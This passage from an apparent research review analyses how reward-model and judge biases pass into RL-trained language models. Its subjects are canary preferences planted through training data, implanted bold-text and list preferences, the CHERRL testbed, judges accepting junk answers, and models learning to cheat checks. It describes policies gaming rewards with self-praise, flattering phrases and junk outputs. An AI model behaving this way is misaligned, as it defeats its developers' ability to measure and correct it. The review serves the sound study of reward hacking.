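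But it was choosing from a list of seven attributes that its developers had written. The list doesn't include triple spacing or invented quotations, which Wang and colleagues found by searching a reward model's outputs. The autoencoder has many other features, and some might respond to attributes like these, but Liu and colleagues don't label those features and use them only to reconstruct activations.

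## A preference implanted through training data, and how much of it reached the policy

Experimenters who implant a preference know what to look for in the reward model and later in the policy. Wang and colleagues added biases directly to the reward model's score. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, instead put a preference into the training data, so a reward model had to learn it from feedback and a policy then had to learn it from the reward model. They measured the preference at both stages.

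The aim was to audit companies that promise not to train on documents their users upload. An outside auditor can't see the training data, but can upload documents that contain a marker and give feedback that favors an odd style of answer whenever the marker is present. If the company trains on those documents, the model should be slightly more likely to answer in that style when a document contains the marker.

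### A marker, a pattern and biased feedback

The marker was a short bracketed label containing a random string, which Chen and colleagues inserted near the start of a document. They also added an instruction to the query telling the model to put a certain pattern early in its answer if the document contained the marker. The pattern was a row of emoji, a run of alternating punctuation marks, or a random string of capital letters resembling a signature.

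A simulated user accepted each answer with probability 0.6 if it passed a crude quality check and 0.4 if it failed. When the document contained the marker, this probability rose by 0.1 if the answer included the pattern and fell by 0.1 if it didn't. Without the marker, the pattern made no difference. A correction kept the average feedback for marked and unmarked documents about equal, so that the marker alone would not improve the feedback.

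Planted examples made up 1% of the data for both the reward model and the policy. The researchers used two datasets, RepliQA (questions about documents) and QMSUM (meeting summaries), and small policies such as Gemma-2B. For each dataset, they ran the whole process 100 times, each time with new random seeds and a new division of the documents. In 50 runs, they trained the reward model and the policy with the documents. In the other 50, they left the documents out as a control, so that neither network could link the pattern to the marker.

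### The preference at each stage

For the reward model, Chen and colleagues took an answer containing the pattern and compared its scores with and without the marker in the document. For the policy, they measured how much the marker raised the log-probability of the pattern at the point in the answer where it belonged. Writing m for the pattern, the two measures are averages of

reward model bias = r(answer with m | marked document) − r(answer with m | unmarked document)

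policy shift = log π(m | marked document, start of answer) − log π(m | unmarked document, start of answer)

| Dataset | Reward model bias | Policy shift (nats) | "Transmission ratio" |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepliQA | 0.48 | 0.08 | 16.7% |
| QMSUM | 0.53 | 0.12 | 22.6% |

A nat is a unit of natural logarithm. A shift of 0.08 nats means the marker made the pattern about 8% more probable, and 0.12 means about 13%. A pattern with a probability of one in a billion would stay at about one in a billion, so no user would notice. The planted examples also barely changed the policies' scores for agreement with reference answers.

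The shifts seem to come from the implant. Reward models trained without documents had a bias of about zero, and policies trained without planted examples had shifts centered on zero. In a separate test, the researchers put random strings in documents but gave no feedback favoring the strings. Training did not make these strings detectably more probable, so the policies had not simply memorized the documents.

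The reward models appear to have learned the whole preference. They were fitted to the accept-or-reject labels with a loss function that normally makes the score the log-odds of acceptance. For an answer containing the pattern, the marker raises the chance of acceptance from 0.6 to 0.7 or from 0.4 to 0.5, which adds 0.44 or 0.41 to the log-odds. The reward models' measured biases are slightly larger. If the scores are log-odds, nearly all of the drop in the preference's strength happened between the reward model and the policy.

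### Patterns, injection rates and repeated runs

Signature-like strings produced the largest shifts, followed by emoji and then punctuation. Chen and colleagues suggest that such strings are rare enough for the reward model to pick out, yet easy for the policy to produce when an instruction spells them out. The measure may also contribute to the difference, because it adds up log-probabilities over all the pattern's tokens. A random string has more log-probability to gain because every token is hard to predict, while alternating punctuation is easy to continue once it has begun.

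The shift was clear when planted examples made up 1% of the data, weaker at 0.5% and close to zero at 0.1%. However, the researchers lowered the rate for the reward model and the policy together and don't report the reward model's bias at the lower rates. The reward model may not have learned the preference, or the policy may not have learned it from the reward model.

GRPO gave slightly larger shifts than PPO, but the difference could be chance (p ≈ 0.09). Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B gave nearly the same results.

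Policies trained by the same recipe differed considerably. Chen and colleagues set a threshold that 10% of the control policies exceeded. Among policies trained with the documents, 67% exceeded it on RepliQA and 60% on QMSUM. About as many exceeded a much stricter threshold on RepliQA, which only 1% of controls exceeded. Chen and colleagues infer that some policies picked up the preference clearly while others were indistinguishable from controls. The average shift of 0.08 may therefore describe few of the policies. If a third of them had not shifted at all, the rest would average 0.12. These estimates are uncertain, however, and the interval for the RepliQA detection rate runs from 33% to 77%.

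These runs could have directly tested whether reading a reward model predicts what a policy learns. Each run had its own reward model, so the researchers could have checked whether a stronger bias in the reward model went with a larger shift in the policy. But they report only one figure per dataset for the reward model's bias.

### What the transmission ratio leaves out

Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning attenuates a reward model's biases and acts as a "lossy transmission channel". But their ratio divides a change in log-probability by a difference in reward, which have different units. Suppose a developer multiplies every reward and β by 10. The ideal policy and its shift stay the same, but the ratio falls from 17% to 1.7%.

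The ratio also varied within the study. The RepliQA ratio would predict a shift of about 0.09 on QMSUM, but the measured shift was 0.12.

In the ideal policy, the log-odds change by the reward difference divided by β, so perfect transmission would give a ratio of about 1/β for a rare pattern. The appendices give β as 0.04 for GRPO and 0.01 for PPO, so the ratio would be about 25 for GRPO and 100 for PPO. The table uses the reward model bias as the reward difference and ignores GRPO's rescaling of rewards.

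| Dataset | Measured shift | Ideal shift, β = 0.04 (GRPO) | Ideal shift, β = 0.01 (PPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepliQA | 0.08 | 12 | 48 |
| QMSUM | 0.12 | 13 | 53 |

The ratio of 17 to 23% greatly understates the shortfall. A gain of 12 nats multiplies the odds of the pattern by about 160,000. The PPO figures are impossible for some patterns, because a probability cannot exceed 1. A string of eleven random letters has a log-probability of about −36 if every letter is equally likely, so it can gain at most 36 nats, at which point the policy would write it every time. Even with this limit, the measured shifts are less than 1% of the ideal ones for such a string.

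The reward model bias is also an imperfect measure of the policy's incentive, because it compares the same answer across two prompts, while training compares different answers to the same prompt. If the marker raised the score of every answer by 0.48, the bias would be 0.48, but the policy would gain nothing by writing the pattern. The incentive depends on how much more the pattern adds to the score when the marker is present. The feedback rule implies that this is larger than 0.48, since in marked documents the pattern raises the chance of acceptance from 0.5 to 0.7 or from 0.3 to 0.5, and either change adds 0.85 to the log-odds. Using 0.85 would widen the gap between the ideal and measured shifts.

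### Why the policies fell so far short

Chen and colleagues say the attenuation is consistent with the KL penalty, but the ideal shifts already include that penalty through β. Also, if the penalty were the main limit, PPO should have shifted more than GRPO, because its β was a quarter as large. Its average shift was instead slightly smaller. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two algorithms also differed in learning rate and how they scale rewards.

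GRPO's rescaling of rewards does not explain the shortfall either. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that the penalty counts for less when a group's rewards vary less. The ideal RepliQA shift would then be roughly 12 divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which would have to be about 150 to reduce the shift to 0.08. Log-odds for acceptance probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7 have a standard deviation below 1, so the rescaling should make the ideal shift larger.

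The penalty may also act differently in practice than in the formula. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that even an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence can give biased gradients, depending on how the training code uses it. Such an error would have to make the penalty more than a hundred times stronger to explain the whole shortfall.

Incomplete training is a more plausible explanation. The policies went through their prompts only once, and 1% of the prompts had the marker. How often a prompt appears doesn't change the ideal response to it, but it does affect how fast the policy learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that policy gradient methods raise the reward slowly when rewards vary little among the starting policy's responses. If half the responses to marked documents contain the pattern and it adds 0.48 to the score, it adds about 0.058 to the reward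 variance on those prompts, but less than 0.0006 on average over all prompts. The theorem concerns the total reward, but a preference that adds so little to its variance would probably also be slow to learn.

The result also depends heavily on how often the starting policy obeyed the instruction during training. If it never wrote the pattern, training had nothing to reinforce. If it already wrote the pattern in 90% of its answers, training could raise the pattern's log-probability by at most 0.105, however large the reward. Chen and colleagues worded the instruction forcefully so that the pattern would appear early in training, but they don't report how often it did.

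The test may have missed some of what the policies learned, because the held-out queries omitted the instruction. A policy could have become much more likely to obey the instruction and still show almost no shift when given only the marker. The test also checked for the pattern at one fixed point in a reference answer, so it would miss a policy that had learned to put the pattern somewhere else. Repeating the measurement with the instruction in the query, before and after training, would show whether the policies had tied the preference to the instruction. Training some policies for longer would show whether the shift was still growing.

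### Implanting a taste for bold text and lists

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) implanted a preference that did not depend on a marker. They started with UltraFeedback, a preference dataset labelled by GPT-4, and removed every pair in which either response contained a format they were studying, leaving 71,600 pairs. They then added a small number of pairs in which a response with bold text or a list was preferred to one without it, and trained reward models on the mixture.

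| Share of added pairs | Reward model prefers bold | Reward model prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The last row corresponds to about 500 added pairs. Another reward model, trained with both kinds of pairs, preferred bold text 83% of the time and lists 80% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues began by using this last reward model for best-of-N sampling from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. As N grew, the share of chosen responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases are modest for such a strong preference. If every prompt had the same 42.8% chance of a bold response, and bold beat plain text 83% of the time, choosing the better of just two responses would raise the share to 59%.

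Incomplete training cannot explain this gap, because best-of-N does not train the policy. Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula for the change in an attribute's share:

change = N × Cov(attribute, Uᴺ⁻¹)

Here U is the share of the starting model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher than the given response. The covariance is zero on any prompt where the model always or never uses bold text, and how often the model uses it probably varies widely across real prompts. The covariance also shrinks when differences in content affect the score more than bold text does.

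Training moved the policy much further. Zhang and colleagues started from a version of Llama-3-8B that rarely used bold text. They had the reward model pick the best and worst of five responses to each prompt, then trained on those pairs with DPO. The offline version used only responses from the starting model, while the iterative version split the prompts into three rounds and sampled new responses from the updated policy each time. They also trained a policy with PPO.

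| Policy | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

After one round on a third of the prompts, iterative DPO had amplified the formats about as much as offline DPO did on all the prompts, so fresh sampling seems to matter more than the amount of data. When 0.37% of responses have bold text, about 2% of groups of five contain at least one bolded response. At 4.2%, about 19% do, so the reward model has many more opportunities to rank a bolded response above a plain one.

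In the PPO run, the log of the share of responses with bold text rose by about 4.1, compared with shifts of 0.08 and 0.12 in the canary study. The two studies used different measures, but the difference is large given that planted examples made up only about 1 or 2% of the reward model's data in both. The formatting preference that Zhang and colleagues planted could affect the reward on any prompt, so the policy had a chance to learn it throughout training, whereas the canary preference applied to only 1% of the policy's prompts.

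Some of the increase in formatting would have happened without the implant. The reward model trained with no added pairs also made bold text and lists more common, in both best-of-N sampling and offline DPO. Other researchers ran iterative DPO on the same starting model, using a reward model that had no implant and was trained on more preference data. Their policy used bold text in 41.5% of responses, compared with 26.9% in the implanted run. A preference for bold text is common in reward models. ArmoRM, one of the two that Nadaf examined, preferred the bold version of a response 98% of the time. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also gives examples in which DPO with an ordinary reward model led Llama and Gemma policies to use more bold text and paragraph breaks.

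Zhang and colleagues did not report iterative DPO or PPO runs with their own unbiased reward model, so the share of the increase due to the implant is unknown. The much smaller shifts in the canary study can be attributed to the implant with more confidence, because that study included 50 control policies for each dataset.

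## Four biases implanted in a judge, and which ones the policy learned

The canary and formatting preferences in the previous section reached the policy through a reward model, which first had to learn them from data. CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), a testbed that researchers released in June 2026, skips that step. In place of a reward model, a language-model judge scores each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The researchers add a bonus when the response shows an attribute they have chosen, so they know what the reward favors and by how much, as if they had interpreted a reward model without error.

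### One bonus, four biases

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with GRPO and used the larger Qwen3.5-27B as the judge. They took prompts from two public datasets. VerInstruct contains instructions with checkable constraints, and HealthBench contains medical conversations with rubrics for grading the answers.

There were eight runs, one for each combination of four attributes and two datasets, VerInstruct and HealthBench. Each run rewarded one attribute with a bonus of up to 0.5, on top of a task score between 0 and 1. The first attribute was a choice of words, which meant "empower" and related words on VerInstruct and a closing phrase such as "feel free to ask" on HealthBench. The second was a tone of blessing or reassurance, usually in the last lines. The third was self-praise, such as a closing remark that the answer meets all the user's needs. The fourth was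 a set format, which on VerInstruct meant a response in three marked parts.

The researchers also recorded the task score without the bonus. To check it, two of them hand-graded responses from 24 points in training, and their grades differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

### Six runs out of eight

The table gives the training step at which the policy began to exploit each bias. The range in brackets shows how much this step changes under stricter or looser definitions of when exploitation began.

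| Bias | VerInstruct | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Specific words | 116 (115–161) | 91 (91–95) |
| Tone | not exploited | 68 (68–79) |
| Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 460 (460–466) |
| Set format | 301 (301–443) | not exploited |

Someone who knew the reward perfectly would have predicted exploitation in all eight runs and been wrong about two. They would also have had no reason to expect the policy to exploit one bias at step 68 and another at step 478, since every bias earned the same maximum bonus. The number of biases exploited also depends on how long training lasts. If every run had stopped at step 400, the policy would have exploited only four of the eight.

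Two conditions define the onset. The reward with the bonus must exceed the reward without it by an average of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12, and the attribute must appear in at least 15, 20, 25 or 30% of the highest-scoring responses. The researchers tried all twelve combinations of these thresholds and used the most common resulting step as the onset.

The gap between the two rewards is the average bonus, so the policy meets the first condition once it collects 16 to 24% of the maximum bonus, even if its task score doesn't fall. Both conditions depend on the level of the attribute rather than its rise since the start of training. A policy that starts out showing the attribute in a tenth of its responses therefore has less far to go than one that almost never shows it, and the onset partly reflects how common the attribute was to begin with. The researchers note that the rewarded words on VerInstruct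 appeared at a low rate before the policy began to rely on them.

Examining responses from the run gave much better information about timing. The researchers built a language-model agent that searched the saved responses for signs of exploitation. It saw the prompts, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus or what the bonus was for. With the better of two underlying models, the agent placed the onset inside the range for four of the six exploited biases and missed by 5 and 6 steps for the other two. Because it worked on finished runs, it could identify when exploitation had begun but couldn't predict it in advance.

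### Whether the bias accompanies good work

The researchers use discoverability to explain why the policy found some biases sooner than others. They propose that a policy finds a bias earlier when the responses that show it also tend to do the task well. Such responses receive reward for their quality as well as the bonus, and GRPO reinforces everything in them. Hahm and colleagues found that selection can make an attribute more common even under reward models that disfavor it, when the attribute accompanies higher quality.

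The researchers measure this association with an odds ratio, using responses from the first 60 training steps. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses show the attribute. Of those 100, 40 do the task well and 60 do not, so the odds of doing well are 40/60, or 0.667. Of the other 900, 393 do the task well and 507 do not, so their odds are 0.775. The odds ratio is 0.667/0.775, or 0.86. A ratio of 1 would mean no association, so 0.86 means that responses with the attribute are slightly less likely to do the task well.

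The researchers conclude that the policy discovered biases earlier when they were more closely associated with task success. They also repeated two of the settings with smaller and larger bonuses, which lets readers check how stable the measure is.

| Setting | Bonus | Odds ratio, first 30 steps | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, words | 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 133 |
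| | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 91 |
| | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 70 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 316 |
| | 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.86 | 301 |
| | 1.0 | 1.07 | 0.95 | 262 |

In the table, the words have both the higher odds ratio (0.91 against 0.86) and the earlier onset, as the explanation requires, only with the main bonus of 0.5 and the 60-step window. With the same window and a bonus of 0.3 or 1.0, the format has the higher odds ratio, but the policy still exploits it about 200 steps later than the words. With the 30-step window, the format has the higher odds ratio at every bonus size.

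The measure also varies too much to support fine distinctions. For the words on HealthBench, the 60-step odds ratio ranges from 0.79 to 0.91 depending on the bonus. That spread of 0.12 is more than twice the 0.05 difference between the two settings in the main runs.

Even if the odds ratios were exact, differences this small could hardly delay a bias by 200 steps through the credit for quality. The reasoning behind the push toward step breaks in Du and colleagues' mathematics runs also covers a reward with a bonus:

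push on the attribute = p(1 − p) × (bonus + d) / s

p is the share of a group's responses that show the attribute, d is their average task score minus that of the group's other responses, and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A good response scores 1 and a poor one scores 0. In the worked example, 40% of the responses with the attribute and 43.7% of the others are good, so d is −0.037. With a bonus of 0.5, the bracket is 0.463. If the odds ratio were 0.91 instead of 0.86, d would be about −0.023 and the bracket would be 0.477, only 3% larger.

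The share of responses that show the attribute matters much more. If it drops from 10% to 1%, p(1 − p) drops from 0.09 to 0.0099, so the push is about nine times weaker for the same s. A stronger association would matter more. An attribute that lowered the task score by 0.5 would cancel the bonus completely, but the odds ratios in the table are too close to 1 for an effect that large.

The researchers also took the measurement too late. On HealthBench, the policy began to exploit the tone bias at step 68, eight steps after the measurement window closed, so most of the training it needed to learn the bias had already happened by the end of the window. The odds ratio therefore describes a policy partway through learning, and a developer could not have had it before training. Sampling the starting policy would have avoided this.

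Pooling responses across prompts could also distort the odds ratio. Friendly closings might be more common on easy questions, which the policy answers well. The closings would then be associated with good answers across the whole dataset, even if they made no difference on any single question. GRPO compares responses only within a prompt, so the relevant odds ratio is the one among responses to the same prompt.

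### Two biases the policy never found

In the two runs where the policy did not exploit the bias, the researchers suggest that it seldom produced the rewarded feature by chance and so would seldom have received the bonus. They think polite closings are rare in answers to VerInstruct's instructions, and rigid formats are rare in answers to complex medical questions. The total reward and the task score stayed close together in both runs. The researchers conjecture that much longer training would let the policy discover these biases.

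An odds ratio doesn't measure how rare an attribute is. If only 10 responses in the worked example had the attribute and 4 of them did the task well, their odds of doing it well would still be 0.667 and the ratio would hardly change, but the policy would receive a tenth as many bonuses. The researchers therefore explain the order of six runs by association and the outcome of the other two by rarity, but the attribute odds rule and the push formula both require the starting rate for every run.

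Rarity may also explain some of the differences among the six. Reassuring closings are natural in medical advice, and the policy exploited that tone on HealthBench sooner than any other bias. Self-praise seems unusual in answers to either dataset, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it on both. This is a guess based on what such answers normally look like. Counting how often each attribute appears in the starting policy's responses would be an easy way to test it.

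In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) did make this kind of count before training, using flaws that judges already had. Their judges compare a mathematics answer with a reference solution, and some accept junk such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The researchers first fine-tuned the policy to produce 14 such patterns more often. For each pattern, they then multiplied the rate at which this starting policy produced it by the rate at which the judge accepted it.

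The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the right pattern in only 6. Someone auditing the judge without examining the policy would learn that acceptance rate, so half of the correct forecasts in this experiment also depended on knowing the policy.

Lyu and colleagues also measured exploitation as a rise from its level at step 0, which avoids the problem with CHERRL's definition of onset. In their runs, however, the patterns competed, and the forecast was about which would dominate. CHERRL rewarded one bias at a time, so the question there is whether and when the policy finds it.

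### How quickly a bias spreads

The CHERRL researchers use "exploitability" to mean how quickly a policy's use of a bias spreads once the policy has found it. They link it to how reliably the model can produce the pattern on request. Qwen3-4B produced the set format 66% of the time when asked, and the other three patterns 95 to 100% of the time. Exploitability is separate from how quickly the policy discovers a bias. Self-praise, for example, is easy to produce, but the policy took a long time to discover it.

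The table shows how quickly two of the biases spread in runs with different bonuses. It gives the step at which the attribute's prevalence passed each level.

| Bonus | HealthBench, words: 20% → 60% | VerInstruct, format: 20% → 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 139 → 168 | 171 → 311 |
| 0.5 | 93 → 111 | 171 → 311 |
| 1.0 | 80 → 100 | 169 → 312 |

With the main bonus, the rewarded words gained 40 percentage points in 18 steps, while the format took 140 steps to gain 10 points, about thirty times slower. The researchers' explanation is consistent with the format being slower, but it doesn't easily account for such a large gap. If an attempt at the format succeeds 66% of the time, it earns an average bonus of 0.33, compared with 0.475 to 0.5 for an attempt at one of the easier patterns. A bonus that is a third smaller should slow learning somewhat, but not nearly thirtyfold. The researchers also raised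 the format's bonus from 0.3 to 1.0, which more than makes up for the failed attempts, and the format spread no faster.

Something else probably kept the policy from using the format more often. Many VerInstruct prompts set their own requirements for the answer, which a three-part layout might violate. The 66% average could then combine prompts where the model can almost always produce the format with prompts where it almost never can. The policy would adopt the format on the first group and make little progress on the second, whatever the bonus. Comparing how far the format spread in each group would show whether this happened.

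The format is also the only one of the four patterns the model had trouble producing, and the policy exploited it in one run. The evidence for exploitability therefore comes from a single run that differs from the other five in several ways.

### Changing the size of the bonus

On HealthBench, the policy learned the words sooner when the bias toward them was stronger. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70, and the words reached 20% prevalence at step 80 instead of step 139.

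The effect grows less than the bonus does, partly because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose that 10% of responses have the attribute and that the task scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. With a bonus of 0.3, the total standard deviation is about 0.22, so the bonus is worth 1.37 units of credit. With a bonus of 1.0, the total rises to 0.36 because the bonus itself adds much of the variation, and the bonus is worth 2.77 units. A bonus 3.3 times as large therefore gives only about twice the credit.

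For the format on VerInstruct, the onset moved from step 316 to step 262, but the prevalence figures barely changed. Part of this shift may come from how onset is defined, because a larger bonus widens the gap between the two rewards even if the policy behaves the same way. If the researchers kept the same thresholds, a gap of 0.10 required a third of the maximum bonus in the weakest condition but only a tenth in the strongest, so the onset would come earlier.

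The policy exploited the words before the format regardless of bonus size. Even when the bonus for the words was 0.3, the policy exploited them 129 steps before it exploited the format with a bonus of 1.0. Ranking the two biases by reward strength would therefore have predicted the wrong order.

### One model and one run per setting

The researchers trained one policy model once per setting, so variation between runs could account for some of the differences in onset. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) measured this variation in *SimHack* by training the same model, Qwen3-4B, ten times with each of eight recipes on programming tasks with a loophole. When they used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five, the error averaged 23.5%, and for one recipe it was 44.5%. Single runs would normally differ by more than medians of five do.

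Their tasks and their definition of onset differed, so these figures are only a rough guide to CHERRL. They suggest that the order of the three earliest biases, at steps 68, 91 and 116, could easily change in repeat runs. The order of the two self-praise runs, at 460 and 478, is not meaningful. But chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the three early onsets and the three late ones.

That makes the data closer to two groups of three than to six separate points. A measure unrelated to the onset would rank all three early biases above all three late ones by chance one time in twenty, and more often if the researchers could have chosen among several windows or measures. The early group is also less varied than it looks, because "feel free to ask" and a reassuring last line are both friendly ways to end a medical answer.

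Deng and colleagues' results also suggest that the starting rate alone is not an adequate replacement for the odds ratio. In their runs, a policy that exploited the loophole more often before training sometimes took longer to reach the onset. Changing the order of the prompts, the learning rate or the number of responses per prompt also moved the onset, even when the starting policy stayed the same.

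CHERRL cannot test whether an interpreter would have found the four biases, because the researchers added the bonus outside the judge and did not examine the judge's internals. The bonus also always pushed in one direction, whereas a learned preference can vary by topic, as Skywork-V2-8B's preference for triple spacing did. Knowing the reward in CHERRL should therefore have been more useful for forecasting than knowing an ordinary reward model's biases, but a forecast based on it was still wrong for two of the eight runs.

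## What the starting model contributes

Two of CHERRL's eight runs never led to exploitation, which may be because the starting policy rarely produced the exploitable behavior, but the researchers did not vary the starting policy to test this. Other researchers have changed the starting model while keeping the reward fixed, or rewarded two behaviors equally and observed which one the policy learned.

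### Features that are easy to detect

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) is an early study that took the second approach. It used PPO to train GPT-2, a small language model, to continue film reviews. A sentiment classifier rewarded positive continuations if the prompt contained a target feature, such as an opening hyphen, and negative ones otherwise. A spurious feature usually appeared in the same prompts as the target. When the two always appear together, a policy gets the same reward for responding to either one, so the reward doesn't determine which the policy learns.

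Cruz and colleagues tried to predict this from two quantities, extractability and evidence. Extractability is how easily a model can detect a feature before reinforcement learning. To measure it, they trained a classifier to detect the feature and computed how many bits it would take to transmit the correct labels to someone who already had the texts. The faster the classifier learns, the fewer bits this takes. Evidence is the share of training prompts that have the spurious feature but not the target, which shows that the spurious feature is unreliable.

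The table shows four of their six tasks. A high ratio means the target is the easier feature to detect. The last column gives the evidence the policy needed to earn high reward on test prompts that had only the spurious feature.

| Target feature | Spurious feature | Bits for target | Bits for spurious | Ratio | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Opening hyphen | 907 | 171 | 0.19 | 50% |
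| Rating of 6 or more out of 10 | The word "review" | 207 | 117 | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Opening "A" | 174 | 113 | 0.65 | 1% |
| Opening hyphen | Even number of spaces | 159 | 897 | 5.64 | none |

When training gave no evidence to distinguish the two features, the policy received more reward on test prompts that separated them if the target feature was easier to detect. Cruz and colleagues call this correlation statistically significant, but they show only a fitted curve and give no coefficient. They also left out runs in which the policy failed on prompts that had neither feature.

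The 50% in the top row is doubtful. Prompts with only the spurious feature call for a negative review, so a policy that always writes negative reviews scores well on them. Cruz and colleagues suspect the policy did this, because reward on prompts with both features fell sharply in that task when evidence was high.

Extractability is a property of the starting model, so different features might be easy to extract from a model with different pretraining. But the study compared different features in one model and did not test the same feature across different models.

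### Raising and lowering the starting probability

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) varied the starting model. The reward was 1 if the response contained a particular line of film dialogue and 0 otherwise, with a penalty for rambling. They prepared three versions of each model: one unmodified, one fine-tuned to produce the line more often and one fine-tuned to avoid it. The table shows how often each version produced the line in 10,000 samples, before and after reinforcement learning.

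| Model | Fine-tuned toward the line | Unmodified | Fine-tuned away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

A forecast based only on the reward would have been the same for all twelve runs, but the policy learned the line almost perfectly in five and not at all in another five. Model size did not help predict which runs would succeed, since the largest unmodified model learned none of it.

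The attribute odds rule, which describes ideal training, also fits badly. If responses with and without the line do not otherwise differ in reward, the rule predicts that training multiplies the odds of the line by the same factor whatever the starting rate. For the unmodified models with a measurable rate, the factor was about 2.3 for Qwen2-1.5B, 23 for Qwen3-1.7B and more than 10,000 for Qwen2-7B. Training of limited length therefore widened the differences between starting models far more than the rule predicts. Clay and colleagues describe Qwen3-1.7B as having failed, but a twentyfold increase in the odds would still matter to a developer worried about a bad habit.

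The version tuned toward the line also learned to answer with quotations in general, because four fifths of its fine-tuning examples were other film quotations. Fine-tuning another version on those other quotations alone would separate this general effect from the effect of training on the line itself.

Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and one problem from the AIME, a difficult mathematics contest. Reinforcement learning raised the unmodified model's success rate from 3.9% to 10.2%, and raised the success rate of a version fine-tuned on the solution from 26.6% to 85.9%. Qwen2-7B had started at a similar rate on the film line, 3.5%, but reached 99.9%, so no single cutoff in the starting rate predicts what a policy will learn.

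The unmodified model overcame most of this obstacle, reaching 92.2%, when a language-model judge instead gave partial credit for five intermediate steps of the solution. Like this judge, reward models grade every response rather than checking for one exact result, so a forecaster should count partial as well as complete versions of an attribute in the starting policy's responses. However, the version fine-tuned away from the solution earned more and more partial credit but never reached the right answer.

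Developers can accidentally raise a starting rate. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) found that models learned to cheat on a programmed check when as little as 1% of their fine-tuning examples showed cheating, and that later reinforcement learning amplified the cheating. The loophole in the reward was the same with or without those examples. But Deng and colleagues found in *SimHack* that a higher starting rate does not always mean earlier exploitation.

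Clay and colleagues also tried random rewards, which favor no response over any other. An interpreter would correctly find no preference in such a reward and might forecast no change. But when two models were each trained on 100 mathematics prompts, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on mathematics benchmarks, while a version of OLMo 3 fell from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K. The prompts came from different datasets, which may account for some of the contrast. Clay and colleagues suggest that training on few prompts reinforces whatever the model was already likely to write. This explanation fits Qwen better than OLMo, which had been answering most GSM8K problems correctly.

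### Reward variance, with two responses

A small example shows why a low starting probability slows learning so much. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The policy writes A with probability p, and the reward model scores A higher by d. A language model computes such probabilities from a number for each response, called a logit. Write s for A's logit minus B's, so that

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

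The average reward is B's score plus p × d. Its slope with respect to A's logit is p(1 − p)d, and with respect to B's logit it is −p(1 − p)d. Gradient ascent moves each logit in proportion to its slope, so

rate of change of s = 2p(1 − p)d

The variance of the reward over the policy's own samples is p(1 − p)d². The rate is therefore twice the variance divided by d. (The KL penalty is missing here, but it exerts no force at the start of training, when the policy still equals the reference policy.)

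When d is 1, a policy that starts with p at 0.1 has a reward variance of 0.09. One that starts at 0.001 has a variance of about 0.001, so its s changes about 90 times more slowly at first. Learning speeds up as A becomes more common. Solving the equation shows that p reaches one half after about 6.6 units of training time from a start of 0.1, and about 506 units from a start of 0.001. The formula for the ideal policy does not show this difference. With β at 0.05, it multiplies the odds of A by exp(20), or about 485 million, so both policies would end up writing A nearly every time.

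With groups of 16 responses, GRPO's rescaling of rewards reduces the 90-fold difference in initial speed only to about 66-fold. The reduction is small because 98% of the groups from the policy that rarely writes A contain no A, and those groups produce no update.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves a more general version for language models. The minimum time needed to raise the reward by a given amount is inversely proportional to the cube root of the average variance, so if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time grows tenfold.

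Which of two reward models is better can depend on the policy being trained. Suppose responses A and C are equally good, but one reward model gives high reward only to A and another only to C. A policy that sometimes writes A and almost never writes C will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes writes C and almost never writes A.

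The same study tested this with four public reward models and several starting policies. The table shows how much each policy's responses improved, measured by ArmoRM scores, which stood in for human judgment.

| Starting policy | GRM (Gemma version) | GRM (Llama version) | Tulu | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
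| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |

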